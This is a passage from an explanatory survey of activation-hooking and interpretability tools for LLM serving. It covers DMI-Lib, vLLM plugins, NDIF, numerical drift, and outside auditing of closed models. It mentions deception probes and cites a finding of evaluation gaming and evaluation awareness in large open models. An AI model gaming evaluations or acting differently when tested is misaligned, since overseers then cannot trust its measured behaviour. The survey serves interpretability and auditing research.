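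*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the connection between the GPU and the computer's main memory also limits how much data a hook can save. If the model produces activations faster than the connection can carry them, they fill up GPU memory. The model then has to pause, or the software has to discard some of the data.

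### What hooks cost in speed

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, which copies activations into a reserved part of GPU memory and moves them out while the model keeps running. They tested it on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using seven hooks per layer. DMI-Lib added 3.6% to the running time on average, compared with 47% for PyTorch hooks and 62% for NNsight.

Even with DMI-Lib, processing prompts took about seven to eight times as long when all 325 hooks were on, including those that save attention tables. Hooks can also change the model's output slightly. The output stayed identical at most positions, but hooks on queries and keys interrupted a fused operation and changed the rounding at 16-bit precision.

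vLLM has had its own way to save activations since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it reuses a feature built for draft models, small models that guess the next few tokens to speed up a large one. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a path for moving them. The new feature sends them to a dummy draft model that only stores them, and then writes them to a file. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, it can save activations for both prompts and generated text, but the documentation describes no way to edit them.

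*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM plugin that can both read and steer activations. Yu and colleagues found an earlier version unusable in live service because it increased the time to the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252. The November 2026 version builds its operations into the CUDA graphs, which should remove much of that delay.

| Tool | What it reads | Can it edit? | Reported slowdown |
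|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's built-in feature | Residual stream | No | No figure |
| *vLLM-Lens* | Residual stream | Yes | About 20% |
| vLLM Hook v1 (Ko and colleagues) | Residual stream, queries, keys | Yes | "Small", no figure |
| DMI-Lib (Yu and colleagues) | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, feed-forward layers, logits | No | About 6% in live service |

The slowdowns were measured in different tests, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The vLLM-Lens plugin has the clearest results on very large models. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs.

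*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a logit lens and steering system for models split over four GPUs. The system stores the newest token's activations at each step and applies the output matrix only after the model finishes writing. This saves memory because a Llama 3.1 70B activation has 8,192 numbers, while a full list of token scores has about 128,000. The reported average speeds are 23 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B, 21 for the 70B version, and 17 to 28.5 for three Qwen3 models.

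These speeds need checking before anyone relies on them. The summary table's caption still contains a reminder to replace dummy values with measured ones, and the abstract gives 20 to 100 tokens per second, far above anything in the tables. The steering results include layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The claimed 41-fold speed-up is relative to software that reruns the model for every layer, so it doesn't show how much the hooks slow the model down. The 8B model was also barely faster than the 70B one, which suggests that something other than the model's computation took most of the time.

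### NDIF: experiments on a shared model

Researchers without enough GPUs can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that hosts large open-weight models on a US government-funded computing cluster. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain, the researcher writes an experiment in NNsight, which converts it into a list of operations and sends the list to the server. The server runs these operations inside an already loaded model and returns only the values the researcher chose to save. If the model is split over several GPUs, the server first joins the pieces of each activation, so the researcher can write the same code as for one GPU. The experiment can't permanently change the model, so many researchers can share one copy.

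They compared NDIF with running the same models on their own hardware, using activation patching on 32 prompts:

| Task | Own hardware | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Loading Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Patching Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Loading Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Patching Llama 3.1 70B | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

NDIF is much faster for a single experiment on the larger model. This advantage disappears over a long series of experiments, because a researcher with enough GPUs loads the model only once. NDIF users may also have to wait for each other. In a test with up to 100 simultaneous users, the typical response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

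Researchers can save time by doing as much of the analysis as possible on the server. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of the tests, downloading the 1.3 GB from the earlier example would take about 22 seconds, whereas a probe's scores for the same text would arrive almost at once.

NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) models, so a researcher who wants to study a newer model such as DeepSeek-V4 may have to host it themselves. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the government-funded computers are for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware.

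### Do readings survive a change of software or precision?

A researcher may build a probe with Hugging Face's code and then use it on a serving engine, which gives slightly different activations. One reason is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) adds that engines may store keys and values at lower precision and fuse different steps. *QUADS* (2026) compared a training engine with a serving engine at the same 16-bit precision and found that the differences were consistently larger in certain coordinates.

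Probes seem to tolerate rounding differences well. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, then changed the batch size and switched between 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats. The probes' verdicts before and after each change had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, above 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The few verdicts that changed were close to the threshold.

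The models' choice of next token was less stable. A new engine could therefore change a model's answer, and a probe's result might change because the text is different. Khatri recommends measuring this separately from the effect of rounding.

A hook in the wrong place causes a much larger error than rounding. The *Undercurrent* test runs the same model in Hugging Face's code and in vLLM and requires the captured activations to agree within 0.1%. Capturing the feed-forward output by mistake gives an error about as large as the activation itself. The test uses tiny models with random weights at 32-bit precision, so it checks the hook's position but doesn't measure how much a large model's activations drift. The last layer needs extra care because vLLM, unlike Hugging Face, saves that layer's output before the final normalisation.

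Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes activations more. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) computed steering vectors in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same models. Cosine similarity with the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for the 8-bit vectors and 0.945 to 0.990 for the 4-bit ones. The lowest value, from a Llama model, corresponds to an angle of 19 degrees. The paper uses this similarity to explain why it found no clear difference in steering between precisions. The carried refusal directions in the 110-pair study also worked in its two largest models, which ran at 4-bit precision.

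Even so, quantisation detectably changes a model's activations. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a linear classifier could distinguish 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model almost perfectly from the residual stream, although they could not be told apart by their text. The classifier was just as accurate after the vectors had been scaled to the same length. If a researcher collects honest answers from a 16-bit model and deceptive ones from a 4-bit copy, a probe trained on them might therefore learn to detect precision instead of deception. Both classes should come from the same version of the model.

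*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) checked whether a commercially hosted model behaves like the public weights. The study used Llama 3.3 70B, hosted by Together with the company's own speed optimisations, and gave it requests with a mildly inappropriate framing, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. On 42 of 100 requests, the hosted model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali then ran the public weights locally on 50 of the requests, and a panel of AI judges gave 48 of the new answers the same label as the hosted ones. The other two may have differed by chance, because only the hosted run had some randomness in its word choice.

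This comparison covers only answers, but the study also has indirect evidence about activations. A probe on the local model predicted which requests had led the hosted model to ask a question, with 87% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). Some of that accuracy comes from recognising ambiguous requests, since a similar probe on a 1B Llama model reached 72%.

### Are open models good evidence about closed ones?

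Most research on activations uses models much weaker than the leading closed ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. In 2024, the median released open-weight model was 10 times as large as the median model studied.

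Some findings hold across open models from different companies, which is the best reason to expect open-model findings to apply to closed models. Refusal directions, for example, carried over between five families and a wide range of sizes. If separately trained models share this structure, a closed model with similar training probably has something like it. Outside researchers can't confirm this, because fitting a map between two models requires activations from both.

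The main reason for doubt is that models from different developers can behave very differently. Jalal-Kamali tested six models on 100 requests to reveal the reasoning behind an answer and 100 that pressed the model to write something with an inappropriate framing.

| Model | Weights | Answered but withheld its reasoning | Refused the framing and offered an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 99% | 89% |
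| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0% | 91% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | 0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 0% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0% | 12% |

Neither open model withheld its reasoning, so researchers can't use them to find out what happens inside GPT-5 when it does. But the table doesn't divide neatly into open and closed models. On the second kind of request, Gemini is much closer to Llama than to Claude. The differences probably depend more on how each developer trains its models than on whether it publishes the weights. (Jalal-Kamali defined the "withheld its reasoning" category after reading some of GPT-5's answers, which may have raised GPT-5's figure.)

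The *vLLM-Lens* post cites a 2026 study by Read and colleagues that found evaluation gaming in the 750B model GLM-5 and awareness of being evaluated in Kimi K2.5, but neither in smaller models. The largest open-weight models are therefore better stand-ins for closed models than smaller ones are when researchers study such behaviour.

How far an open-model result applies to a closed model also depends on the claim. If deception probes miss most lies in several open models, a developer has good reason to test such a probe in its own model before trusting it. A success is weaker evidence, because the developer would still have to build and test a new probe. Researchers can also use an open model to predict what a closed model will write, then test the prediction through the API. A correct prediction would support the idea behind it, but two models can write similar answers for different internal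 reasons.

### What outside auditors can get

An auditor's options depend on the kind of access:

| Access | What an auditor can do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Test behaviour | Anyone with an API account |
| Token probabilities | Also measure small shifts between possible answers | Users of some APIs, such as OpenAI's |
| Activations on a shared server | Also use probes, steering and patching | NDIF users, for the open-weight models it hosts |
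| Weights | Also choose the software and retrain the model | Anyone with enough hardware, for open-weight models; the developer, for closed ones |

Even text-based tests have limits. Several of the APIs in Jalal-Kamali's study rejected settings that control randomness, so an auditor can't repeat a run exactly. Only DeepSeek-R1 included its reasoning in its responses.

Developers can attach hooks to their own closed models, as Anthropic does with an internal system called Garçon. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher writes, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could instead offer outsiders a service like NDIF, which runs experiments without giving users the weights.

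Such a service would have to limit what it returns. An auditor who could save the vectors that enter and leave a weight matrix could work out the matrix from about as many tokens as it has input dimensions. A developer could make this much harder by returning only results, such as a probe's score or the share of answers that changed after an ablation.

The auditor would also need evidence that the model on the server is the one the public uses. They could send the same prompts to both and compare the answers, as Jalal-Kamali did with Llama. They would need a large and varied set of prompts, including many that bring out the behaviour under investigation. Agreement on 50 prompts about one behaviour wouldn't be enough, because two versions of a model might differ only on certain topics.
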